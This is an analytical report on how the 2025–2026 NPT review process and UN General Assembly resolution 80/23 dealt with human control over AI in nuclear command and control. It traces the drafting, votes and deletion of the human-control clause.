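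Agyeman then forwarded his recommendations to the Review Conference on his own initiative, as a working paper dated 15 May. The French version, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Recommandations formulées par la présidence de la troisième session du Comité préparatoire* (2025), keeps the paragraph on human control. It changes "international law regime" to "instrument", which would normally mean something like a treaty, but this is probably just the translator's choice. According to an explanatory note, the text does not prejudge any party's position. The 2026 conference was therefore free to use or ignore the paragraph. Its president included human control in the early drafts, but the later ones omitted it.

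### The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's recommendations

The next big cross-regional paper did not build on this. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), dated 25 March, does not mention artificial intelligence or human control in any of its 97 paragraphs.

Its twelve sponsors are Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had signed the Stockholm paper eleven months earlier. Chile, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines are parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Because the sponsors include both American allies and critics of deterrence, the paper is a fair indication of what the two groups can agree on.

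The paper contains little argument, as the twelve wrote most of it as sentences that the conference could adopt directly, beginning "The Conference reaffirm" or "The Conference call upon". They start from Article VI and the 2000 promise to eliminate nuclear arsenals, then ask the nuclear-weapon states to set targets for further cuts and to report warhead numbers. They welcome measures to reduce nuclear risk, but describe them as "in no way a substitute for nuclear disarmament".

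The only line on new technology is the eighth of eleven ideas for reducing risk: "Minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The conference would only recognise the relevance of this idea and encourage further work, so a government could satisfy the request just by taking part in discussions.

The twelve probably left AI out because they had no agreed wording on it to reuse. They explain that their recommendations are largely based on their earlier papers, which dealt with subjects such as transparency, the test ban, fissile material and education, and the group had not written a paper on AI in this review cycle. The omission therefore does not necessarily mean that they disagree about AI.

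Other measures on the same list could do more to reduce the risks from AI than a declaration on human control would. De-alerting could give officers hours instead of minutes to question a program's output. Reducing the entanglement of nuclear and conventional weapons would make software and people less likely to mistake one kind of attack for the other. Some nuclear-weapon states would find these measures much harder to accept than a declaration.

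None of the first fifteen working papers that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed for 2026 has AI or emerging technologies in its title, though the numbering reached 71. Titles are also a rough guide, since a paper on nuclear risk may well contain a line on AI.

The paper by Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland may be the most relevant of the fifteen. They want the nuclear-weapon states to report on how they are carrying out Article VI and then answer questions in person. If that became routine, a delegation could ask what a promise of human control covers, without needing a special meeting on AI. But Russia and China have resisted this kind of scrutiny. In comments quoted by Reaching Critical Will, Russia called proposals for greater transparency an attempt to turn the review process into "a tool for oversight and coercion", and China argued that standardised reports would strengthen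 some countries' strategic superiority at the expense of others' security. France, which used to favour more openness, announced in 2026 that it would stop disclosing details of its arsenal.

### Who wants what

The requests differ mainly in how much a nuclear-weapon state would have to change.

| Request | Who has made it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Declare human control | Stockholm Initiative, South Korea, Indonesia, African Group | A statement, which each of the five has already made in some form |
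| Discuss and report | Stockholm Initiative; Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative on nuclear policy generally | Meetings, and some openness about command systems |
| Agree specific limits | Stockholm Initiative on interference with command systems; African Group on delivery systems | Changes to military plans or weapons |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | Reaching Critical Will; the African Group's concern points the same way | Giving up existing or planned tools |

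A declaration is popular because it requires little. It would still have some value in a consensus document, since the five nuclear-weapon states would have made the same promise to all the other parties, and states could cite it at later meetings. American allies have tended to start from wording that the P3 already accept. South Korea's request is the clearest example, and it would also require quite a lot of Russia and China, whose own promises cover less on warning and advice.

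Critics of deterrence are warier of a declaration alone, because they fear it would legitimise nuclear use by humans. That helps explain why the African Group put its demand for human control after the words "Pending the total elimination of these weapons". Ireland raised a related objection in 2024, when it rejected any attempt to legitimise a "responsible versus irresponsible" distinction in relation to nuclear weapons. The Stockholm Initiative, by contrast, praises the P3's 2022 paper without mentioning that the P3 used it to draw that distinction.

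For many of the critics, AI is also a secondary matter. The Non-Aligned Movement is the largest group of NPT parties. Speaking for it about the 2024 summary, Indonesia listed eight concerns, including disarmament, nuclear sharing, no first use and export restrictions, but not AI. The movement submitted eight papers in 2025, on subjects from nuclear testing to the Middle East, and none mentions new technology in its title. The New Agenda Coalition's *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024), submitted by Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, blames that failure for contributing to "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk". On this view, AI makes an existing danger worse, and the way to remove the danger is to remove the weapons.

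The two camps overlap. Mexico belongs to both the New Agenda Coalition and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. In 2025, Ireland, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Thailand, all parties to the ban treaty, joined Britain, France and the United States in sponsoring a paper on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. But the texts these states can sign jointly tend to be general, as the single line on technology in the 2026 recommendations suggests.

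The request to keep AI out entirely has the advantage of not requiring a definition of "meaningful" control, but it does require a definition of AI, and it isn't obvious at what point a program that filters radar tracks becomes unacceptable. US Strategic Command already uses AI, so the request could mean removing existing tools as well as not buying new ones. Reaching Critical Will seems to recognise the difficulty, because it also urges delegations to insist on meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. That demand would still matter if governments ignored the request to exclude AI.

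### Starting with safeguards instead

Alvira proposes that the NPT parties first discuss how AI could help the IAEA with safeguards, its checks on civilian nuclear material. She expects the nuclear-weapon states to resist any detailed discussion of their command systems. She also takes seriously a warning by Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment that raising AI in official nuclear talks could undermine what consensus there is on reducing nuclear risks. Discussing safeguards might get governments used to talking about AI together, and they could move on to harder questions if the political will appeared.

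There is a good practical case for using AI in IAEA safeguards. The agency had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and software could pick out the footage an inspector needs to see. It could also compare satellite images of a site to flag new construction, and search foreign-language reports and recordings, where a simple keyword search returns too much and a complicated one misses things. The agency already has a partly autonomous floating robot that checks spent fuel in storage pools. In each case, a human inspector would still draw the conclusion.

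Alvira wants the conference president to hold consultations on emerging technologies and invite the IAEA to present its work. She also suggests an independent group of technical experts and a mandate for the review process to assess scientific developments that affect the treaty. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held something similar in February 2026, before that year's conference. Its online briefing, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, covered AI and all three pillars of the treaty and had an IAEA official on the panel.

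Schiff and Ashtakala make a similar case in a commentary for the European Leadership Network, which takes no position of its own. They think NPT debates dwell too much on escalation, and they extend the argument to civilian nuclear power. Plant operators in South Korea and France already use AI for routine tasks such as diagnosing mechanical faults. Schiff and Ashtakala's most concrete proposal is an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" that would offer training, joint research and regulatory help to operators in developing countries. Unlike a debate about command systems, the center would give many non-nuclear-weapon states something they want from the treaty.

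The proposed sponsors, a coalition of the P3 and the Vienna Group of Ten, are a less convincing choice. The Vienna Group had eleven members in 2025, including Australia, Canada, Ireland and Sweden, but none from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Developing countries might well wonder why they had no part in designing a centre meant for them.

The main objection is that this does not address the danger of AI in nuclear weapons systems. A better camera system in a civilian fuel store would not fix a faulty warning program in a missile command centre, and it improves the part of the treaty that inspectors can already check. Alvira concedes that many non-nuclear-weapon states are wary of strengthening non-proliferation without matching progress on disarmament, and that some would call "depoliticising AI" an oxymoron.

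Safeguards are also contentious. In the 2024 debate where Egypt complained about disarmament wording, its delegate insisted that the IAEA had no mandate to investigate. The Non-Aligned Movement warned the agency against turning voluntary measures into legal obligations. Russia complained that the IAEA's conclusions about Syria rested on "highly likely" logic rather than proven facts. Much of what AI would give an inspector is also a judgement of likelihood, such as the probability that a new building is a reactor. A government under suspicion could object on the same grounds, and could fairly ask who trained the system and on what data. Alvira lists transparency, bias and legal responsibility among the problems the IAEA would have to solve.

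There is reason to doubt that agreement on safeguards would lead to agreement on nuclear command and control, though this doesn't justify denying inspectors useful software. Neither article explains in any detail how one agreement would lead to the other. Disarmament verification, which both Alvira and the Stockholm Initiative mention, might be a better place to start, because AI that helped confirm the dismantling of warheads would at least apply to the states that have them.

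The order of topics may also matter in drafting. Calls to balance risks with benefits helped shape the chair's paragraph in 2025. Elbahtimy writes in *One Day To Go* that in the 2026 negotiations, a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies replaced the wording on human control.

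## The 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9. A majority is enough in the Assembly, whereas a single government can keep language on AI out of an NPT document. None of the nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although most had already promised or supported human control in some form.

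All UN members sit in the General Assembly, including the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions every autumn. The full Assembly, or plenary, then votes again, usually with a similar result.

### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico wrote the draft and submitted it with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, all parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Ten more states joined as sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. The resolution's title refers to the "possible risks" of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

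The preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by stating that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use, and that measures to reduce risk "are not a substitute" for disarmament. It then raises two concerns about AI. The first is that AI could weaken human control, distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and leave them less time, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. The second is that malfunctions, intrusions, biased training data and "hallucinations" (false output that looks plausible) could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

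The preamble also notes the 2024 promise by China and the United States and urges other governments to make similar ones. It then quotes the P3's 2022 formula, but only as French and British policy, although the United States had joined in it. It does not mention Russia.

The four operative paragraphs contain the actual requests:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
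2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The policies should state that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments should also tell relevant forums what they are doing, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in disarmament bodies and at meetings of parties to relevant treaties. The NPT is an obvious candidate.
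4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of the next session, which opened in September 2026.

The first paragraph is broader than any of the national promises because it applies to whole systems, while the governments had spoken of decisions or critical actions. In the earlier example of four suspected missiles, it would cover the program that merged the satellite and radar data. But it wouldn't settle whether the officer who confirmed the attack in two minutes was in control, because the Assembly did not define "control". The second paragraph also has a loophole, since software that ranks a president's options arguably doesn't "initiate" anything. "Nuclear-weapon states" in UN texts normally means the five recognised by the NPT, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say the request to publish policies is not addressed to them.

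### What Mexico gave up

Mexico began consultations in July. Its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October, telling the committee "This is your text", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record. The delegate also stressed that the draft would cost nothing and set up no new mechanism or process.

Egypt voted in favour but was disappointed. Its delegate said on 3 November that the text had lost "a considerable portion" of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still declined to support it. Switzerland said the revisions had improved the text's focus and balance, which helped persuade it to vote yes. Neither delegate listed the passages Mexico had cut. Both speeches are in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

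The final wording looks like the product of bargaining. Reporting is voluntary, and governments can withhold whatever they consider a matter of national security. The resolution refers to "human control" without the word "meaningful" before it, which China had objected to in the NPT talks that May. Iran still praised the resolution for upholding "meaningful human control". Some supporters found even the title too cautious. Egypt and Zimbabwe (2025) both complained that the risks were real, not just possible.

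### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. (The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the date as 6 November, but the UN's record gives 31 October.) Delegations also voted separately on two paragraphs, one on technical failures and one on the 2026 agenda. The country lists in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) show how the nuclear-armed states and the countries under US nuclear protection voted.

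| State | Technical failures (94–8–47) | 2026 agenda (101–7–43) | Whole draft (115–8–44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium, Canada, Japan | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
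| South Korea | No | Abstained | Abstained |
| The other 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

An abstention by a NATO member was fairly mild by the standards of that meeting. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons had voted against the New Agenda Coalition's draft on disarmament commitments, but none of them voted against Mexico's. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to keep the subject on the agenda, which suggests that they wanted to discuss it but did not support Mexico's text.

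The result is harder to reconcile with the Stockholm Initiative's paper. All fourteen of its signatories had asked for human control six months earlier, but only Ethiopia, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Switzerland voted for the resolution demanding it. The nine under US protection abstained, and Argentina voted no. Argentina's vote may have had little to do with AI, since at the same meeting it was the only country to join Israel and the United States in opposing a draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

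The plenary vote on 1 December was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the Central African Republic was the only new opponent, joining Argentina, Burundi and the six nuclear-armed states that had voted no in October. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained again, as RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes.

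### Why states that promise human control did not vote for it

Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate argued on 30 October that AI in nuclear forces could not be separated from broader strategic stability, and that discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons because the subject was so sensitive. Russia also objected, as it usually does to rules on military AI, that the draft was premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control.

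India made a similar point about the lack of common understanding when it explained its abstention, yet in the same speech it declared that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia put its own version of that promise in a national report the following spring. Both could evidently make the promise without first settling the definitions, and these governments seem to object to vague terms mainly when other states write them.

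A more common complaint was that the resolution lacked balance. Japan gave this as its reason for abstaining, and India said that AI might improve nuclear command and control and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Australia and Switzerland voted yes but also wanted more on the benefits. The complaint has some merit, because the preamble mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits software that might help an officer recognise a false alarm. But it is a weak reason for not supporting a demand for human control, which a government could want whether it expected AI to do good or harm.

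Switzerland raised the best technical objections. It thought the paragraph on technical failures confused ordinary digital risks, such as intrusion, with weaknesses specific to AI. It also thought the paragraph might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. In its view, the text also ignored the particular features of human control of nuclear weapons and was too vague about follow-up.

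The P3's reasons are less clear. In their speeches on 30 October, Britain and France explained their votes on other drafts, and the United States did the same on 3 November. The American delegate referred to a joint explanation that France had given on 31 October for several resolutions on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether that explanation covered Mexico's draft.

The American delegate said that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and asked the sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to present them every two or three years instead. These remarks suggest that a new resolution that would return to the agenda a year later was unlikely to appeal to Washington.

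The scope of the demand probably mattered as well. A P3 government whose software discarded radar tracks without anyone looking at them could argue that this was not a "critical" action under the 2022 promise, but it would find it much harder to argue that humans controlled the whole system.

China's abstention fits its record reasonably well. Mexico had quoted the Chinese-American promise with approval and left out the adjective China disliked, so China had little reason to vote no. But China had promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Assembly was asking for much more.

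Australia voted yes, though it depends on American nuclear protection as much as the allies that abstained. Its delegate said the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control, and another about openness on nuclear doctrine. Australia also welcomed the references to existing commitments and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states. An ally could evidently support the text without giving up on deterrence. The allies that abstained may have been reluctant to vote against the P3 on a nuclear question, though Japan did not say so.

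### The Blueprint for Action

A year earlier, the P3 had accepted a multilateral text on human control, the Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. Most of this non-binding declaration deals with military AI in general. Its passage on nuclear weapons repeats the P3's 2022 formula, adding only that human control is without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

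| | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 63 states, by South Korea's later count | 118 states |
| Nuclear-armed supporters | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| What humans should control | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Whole command, control and communications systems |
| Request to publish nuclear policies | No | Yes |
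| How states took part | They endorsed it if they wished | Recorded vote |

The P3 therefore do not object in principle to a multilateral sentence on human control. They accepted one that they had written themselves and that asked them for nothing new. When Mexico added a request to publish policies, widened the scope and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, all three voted no, and Pakistan went from endorsing to abstaining. South Korea, which had hosted the summit, also abstained. (The change of administration in Washington might explain the American vote, but not the British or French ones.)

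China did not endorse the Blueprint, so neither it nor the resolution has the support of all five nuclear-weapon states. The Blueprint was probably the more useful model for drafting an NPT document, because three of the five had already agreed to its wording. But the African Group and others had asked for more than the Blueprint offered, and 118 states had now voted for a resolution that went further.

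### What the resolution can and cannot do

Resolutions of this kind are recommendations. "Demands" is about the strongest verb the Assembly can use, but states do not break international law by ignoring a demand, and the UN has no way to check whether they comply. The Assembly also cannot change the NPT or instruct its parties.

The General Assembly can convene meetings and request reports, and it has done both on military AI in general. An earlier resolution invited governments to submit their views, and Russia responded with written objections to "meaningful human control". In 2025 the First Committee also approved a broader resolution on military AI by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). That resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026.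 *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the talks as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command and control requested neither a meeting nor a report, but it received 48 fewer votes than the broader resolution. Most of the difference came from US allies, which were willing to discuss military AI at the UN but were much warier when the subject was nuclear weapons.

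Opinions differ on how much was left. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) calls the resolution a key platform for continuing talks on the human role in nuclear command systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes it as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS is right that the agenda item lets any government propose a stronger text. But no government has to, and it is unclear whether Mexico or any other did so in October and November 2026.

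The recorded vote on the resolution also shows how many states, and which ones, took each side of a disagreement that NPT meetings tend to hide. A chair's summary would refer only to "some" or "many" states. On these figures, a similar text could have won the two-thirds majority that a Review Conference's draft rules allow as a last resort, since 118 of the 127 states voting for or against were in favour and abstentions do not normally count. But that majority would have included no nuclear-weapon state, so it would be a poor reason for the parties to give up consensus.

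When the NPT parties met in New York less than five months later, delegates could still quote the resolution, and its third paragraph gave them grounds to raise AI in nuclear command and control. The five nuclear-weapon states could reply that none of them had voted for it.

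## How the human control clause was drafted and deleted in 2026

When the NPT parties met in New York on 27 April 2026, they had no agreed wording on AI to build on. According to Schiff and Ashtakala, the failed draft of 2022 had called for more regular dialogue on emerging technologies. The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went much further in his first draft, which called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. He rewrote the clause twice, adding AI by name, and then removed it on 21 May, the day before the conference ended. He kept only a mention of discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, which is about as much as the 2022 draft had called for.

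### The zero draft

*The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that in 2022 delegates did not see a full draft until the last week, and that it grew to 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 on future action. Clauses disappeared between drafts that year too. LCNP (2022), an American lawyers' group that campaigns for disarmament, records that the draft of 22 August 2022 committed the five nuclear-weapon states to a dialogue on a multilateral arms control framework, and that the final draft omitted this commitment. China also kept out a call for a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons.

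Viet wanted more time for bargaining, so he circulated a 13-page, 107-paragraph "zero draft" on 6 May, in the second week. The name suggested that more versions would follow and that delegations need not be alarmed by this one.

*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) and its sequel of the same title are unofficial side-by-side comparisons of the successive drafts. The first covers the zero draft and Rev. 1. Their host labels them user-generated and unverified, but the wording matches the passages that the United Nations and the Arms Control Association quote.

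The human control clause was paragraph 61 of the zero draft. It first noted concern about "recent developments with far reaching implications", without specifying which ones. It then called for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" until their total elimination. The parties were to hold "transparent and evidence-based discussions" to build confidence, and to work towards agreed measures against the risks from emerging technologies. Viet's two examples of these risks were the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, and interference in communications and command and control.

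"Control over nuclear weapons at all times" is broad enough to apply to an underwater drone that had already left its submarine, and arguably to a warhead in storage. But it is also vague, since a government could say that guards, locks and launch codes already amount to human control, whatever software its warning centre uses. Viet also did not say who had to maintain this control, whereas the chair of the 2025 Preparatory Committee had written that the nuclear-weapon states "must reaffirm" it.

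The zero draft did not mention AI. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several delegations complained about this and said the text did too little about AI in nuclear command and control. Many supported the call for human control, and several also wanted the clause to require the nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

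### From weapons to decisions

Viet responded to both requests in Rev. 1, which he circulated on the evening of 13 May. The clause, now paragraph 60, called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". He also inserted "in particular artificial intelligence" after "emerging technologies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, he did so because several states had pressed for stronger language on AI. (The phrase "over decisions to employ" rests on the unofficial comparison alone, though it fits what delegations had asked for.)

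Naming AI made the clause stronger. If the parties had adopted it, the clause would have been their first agreed reference to AI, and governments could no longer have said that the paragraph was mainly about hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks.

The change from control over weapons to control over decisions is harder to judge. It made the clause more precise, because control over a decision is closer to what people fear losing to AI than control over a stored warhead. It also made the clause narrower, since it no longer covered a drone after launch or, on a plain reading, the software that merges warning data before a president sees it.

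The new wording took "control and involvement" from the P3's 2022 formula, but Viet left out the part about actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision. He was therefore asking France, the United Kingdom and the United States for less than they had promised in 2022 and repeated on 1 May, and China for roughly what it had agreed with the United States in 2024. He seems to have been looking for the strongest statement that all five had already made in some form.

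Viet also added that the conference would welcome "nuclear-weapon States' statements made to this effect". This was partly a courtesy that gave the five states credit without asking for anything new. But it would also have brought their separate promises into a document that all the parties had adopted. A delegation at the next conference could then have asked about any of those promises, including the one in Russia's national report, as treaty business.

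### Benefits in, examples out

Rev. 2 followed on the evening of Sunday 17 May. The second comparison, also titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), gives the clause as paragraph 59 and shows five changes to it:

- Viet deleted the opening sentence about recent developments. Nobody lost much by this, because the sentence had never identified them.
- He changed "effective" human control to "full and effective". Elbahtimy quotes the same phrase from Rev. 2. It sounds stronger, but no one had defined either word.
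- He joined the two sentences on discussions and measures. In Rev. 1 the purpose of the discussions had been to build confidence, and a separate sentence asked the parties to work towards agreeing measures. Now the discussions themselves were supposed to lead to measures, which is slightly firmer.
- He removed both examples of risk. This was the most serious loss in Rev. 2, because they were the only specific problems in the paragraph. Interference with command systems had been one of the Stockholm Initiative's main concerns in its 2025 working paper.
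- He added that the discussions should also "maximize the potential benefits" of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation.

The last addition responded to a complaint by India, Japan and others that the General Assembly resolution treated AI only as a danger. Viet limited the benefits to "the disarmament and non-proliferation regime". That phrase would cover software that helps inspectors verify dismantled warheads, but no state could have used it to argue that the conference had endorsed AI in early-warning systems.

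Rev. 2 was probably the version of the clause that made the strongest commitment but gave the least practical guidance. It included human control, a reference to AI by name and talks aimed at agreed measures, but it no longer indicated what those measures might cover.

### Behind closed doors

Delegates did not debate this version of the paragraph in public. On Monday 18 May, Viet invited comments on Rev. 2 one paragraph at a time, starting with the preamble. He opened the afternoon session at paragraph 12, according to an automatic, unofficial transcript from the United Nations (2026). After two full sessions that day, delegates had not finished the preamble. At that pace, they would have needed more than a week to reach the paragraph on human control.

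Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) reports that on Tuesday some states asked for the meeting to be closed. Viet agreed, so campaigners and international organisations had to leave and the UN stopped broadcasting. There was a decent reason to close it, since delegations had been using the open sessions to repeat national positions and, as Elbahtimy points out, a paragraph-by-paragraph reading makes it hard to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. But the public record therefore stops just before the discussions that matter most for this clause.

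Viet circulated Rev. 3 early on Thursday 21 May. He had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preambular paragraphs from 19 to 7. The text no longer declared principles and now began with "States parties to the Treaty decide to", which gave it firmer procedural standing. In a short plenary that morning, he called the draft his best effort at a time when "divergences seem to outnumber convergences", according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026). He asked delegations to judge the document as a whole and not to try to improve individual paragraphs any further.

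The human control paragraph had gone. In its place was a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", as one item in a longer list of ways to reduce risk. Four things disappeared in this exchange:

- the call for human control;
- the name of AI;
- the welcome for what the five had already promised;
- the aim of agreeing on measures.

Less obviously, Rev. 3 also appeared to narrow who would take part in the discussions. The earlier drafts called for discussions "among States parties", which meant all parties to the treaty, but Rev. 3 listed them in a passage asking the five nuclear-weapon states to "explore voluntary measures". It also no longer limited "benefits" to disarmament and non-proliferation. One of the five could therefore have used such a discussion to explain how AI improves its targeting, and claimed to be doing what the conference had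 asked.

Rev. 4, the final draft, which some accounts call CRP.4 after its document code, came out around midnight on 21–22 May. The United Nations confirms that it kept the phrase on risks and benefits and did not mention human control. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, dates the deletion to this draft, but Elbahtimy had already described the deletion on 21 May, when he was working from Rev. 3, so it was almost certainly made before Rev. 4.

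### Who wanted the clause

Support for the clause was unusually broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (Sethi and Samudra 2026), lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Cambodia stressed that the decision to use a nuclear weapon cannot be delegated to an automated system.

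South Korea had abstained on Mexico's General Assembly resolution the previous autumn, so some governments evidently preferred a narrower text in a treaty meeting.

Russia objected. Its stated reason, according to Sethi and Samudra, was that the reference was unnecessary.

Russia had just made its own promise in its national report, so it could say with some justification that the conference was asking for a promise it had already been given. But this would also have made the clause easy for Russia to accept, because in Rev. 1 and Rev. 2 Viet was offering to welcome Russia's own statement.

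Russia's earlier positions suggest that the rest of the paragraph may have bothered it more. It had argued the previous autumn that the subject was mainly for states with nuclear weapons, while the clause asked all the parties to discuss it and aim for agreed measures. If that was the problem, Viet could have kept the sentence on human control and dropped the one on discussions. Instead, he dropped human control entirely and kept a weak form of the discussions. Either Russia disliked both parts or Viet had stopped trying to save the paragraph by then.

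### Did Russia do it alone?

Analysts disagree about who was responsible. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that "Russia alone" had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless", which could well describe Viet's final phrase. Sethi and Samudra also name only Russia as an objector. But they describe the outcome as a refusal by "the nuclear-armed states", which in their view want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip for future negotiations.

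Their account does not really support that last step, because they identify one state that objected and then draw a conclusion about all of them. The bargaining-chip theory also requires someone to have asked for something in return, and they do not mention anyone doing so. Their better argument is the pattern that none of the nuclear-armed states had voted for Mexico's resolution and a softer text failed too a few months later.

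However, the resolution is a poor guide to what the P3 thought of this clause, because it called for much more. Rev. 2 called for less than the P3 had promised on 1 May, and praised them for that promise. China's known objection, from 2025, was to the word "meaningful", which none of Viet's drafts used. The four had little reason to oppose the sentence on human control. They may have been less keen on the sentence about agreeing measures with everyone else.

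Flatoff and Kimball, reporting from New York, say that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together "to methodically eliminate" the draft's commitments to specific actions that would reduce the number or role of nuclear weapons. A promise of human control does neither, and Flatoff and Kimball do not include it. Elbahtimy writes that many non-nuclear-weapon states attributed the deletions on the last day to heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed states, but the human control clause had been removed a day earlier.

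The case against Russia also has weaknesses. Neither Rauf nor Sethi and Samudra date the objection or quote it at any length. In its detailed reports on the debates over the zero draft and Rev. 1, the Arms Control Association names the United States, Russia, France and China as critics of other paragraphs but names no opponent of this one. Russia may have objected later or quietly, or the reporters may have left the objection out in favour of other matters. The UN's automatic transcripts cannot settle the question because the talks went private before the public reading came close to paragraph 59.

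An objection from one nuclear-weapon state was not always enough to get text deleted, so Russia's objection alone does not fully explain why the human control clause was removed. The United States tried to remove the language supporting the test-ban treaty and failed, because the great majority of parties defended it. France said on 15 May that it could not accept a reference to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the United States also objected. The reference stayed in, although the drafts only noted that the treaty exists.

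Delegations could perhaps have saved the human control clause if enough of them had made it a condition, but apparently they did not. The clause had many supporters, but it was probably the top priority for few of them, and that week they were also losing New START, security assurances and much else. Viet was also halving the length of his text, and a paragraph that one of the P5 called unnecessary was an obvious candidate for deletion.

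Most likely, Russia objected, Viet removed the paragraph to get closer to consensus, and the other four did not insist on keeping it. That is far from a joint deletion by the five. The P3 still bear some of the blame, because they had called human control one of their own responsible practices and there is no public sign that they tried to keep the paragraph.

### What else went missing

Viet dropped several stronger disarmament clauses from the same drafts. The wording up to Rev. 2 comes mainly from the unofficial comparisons, and the later entries from Elbahtimy and the United Nations.

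| Clause | Zero draft, 6 May | Rev. 1, 13 May | Rev. 2, 17 May | Rev. 3, 21 May | Rev. 4, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Regret at its expiry; Russia and the United States should negotiate a successor | Regret kept; all five should pursue multilateral frameworks; the two should keep to the old limits meanwhile | Regret and limits kept; wider frameworks now only a subject for discussion | Deleted | Absent |
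| No first use | All five should declare it and adapt their doctrine and forces | Unchanged | Apparently deleted | Absent | Absent |
| Alert levels | "Lowest feasible levels of alert" among suggested measures | Kept, "without prejudice to national security" | Kept | Deleted | Apparently still absent |
| Risk reduction cannot replace elimination | Included | Kept, and moved to the start of the risk reduction paragraph | Kept | Unclear | Unclear |
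| Human control | Over weapons | Over decisions to employ them; AI named | "Full and effective"; benefits added | Deleted | Absent |

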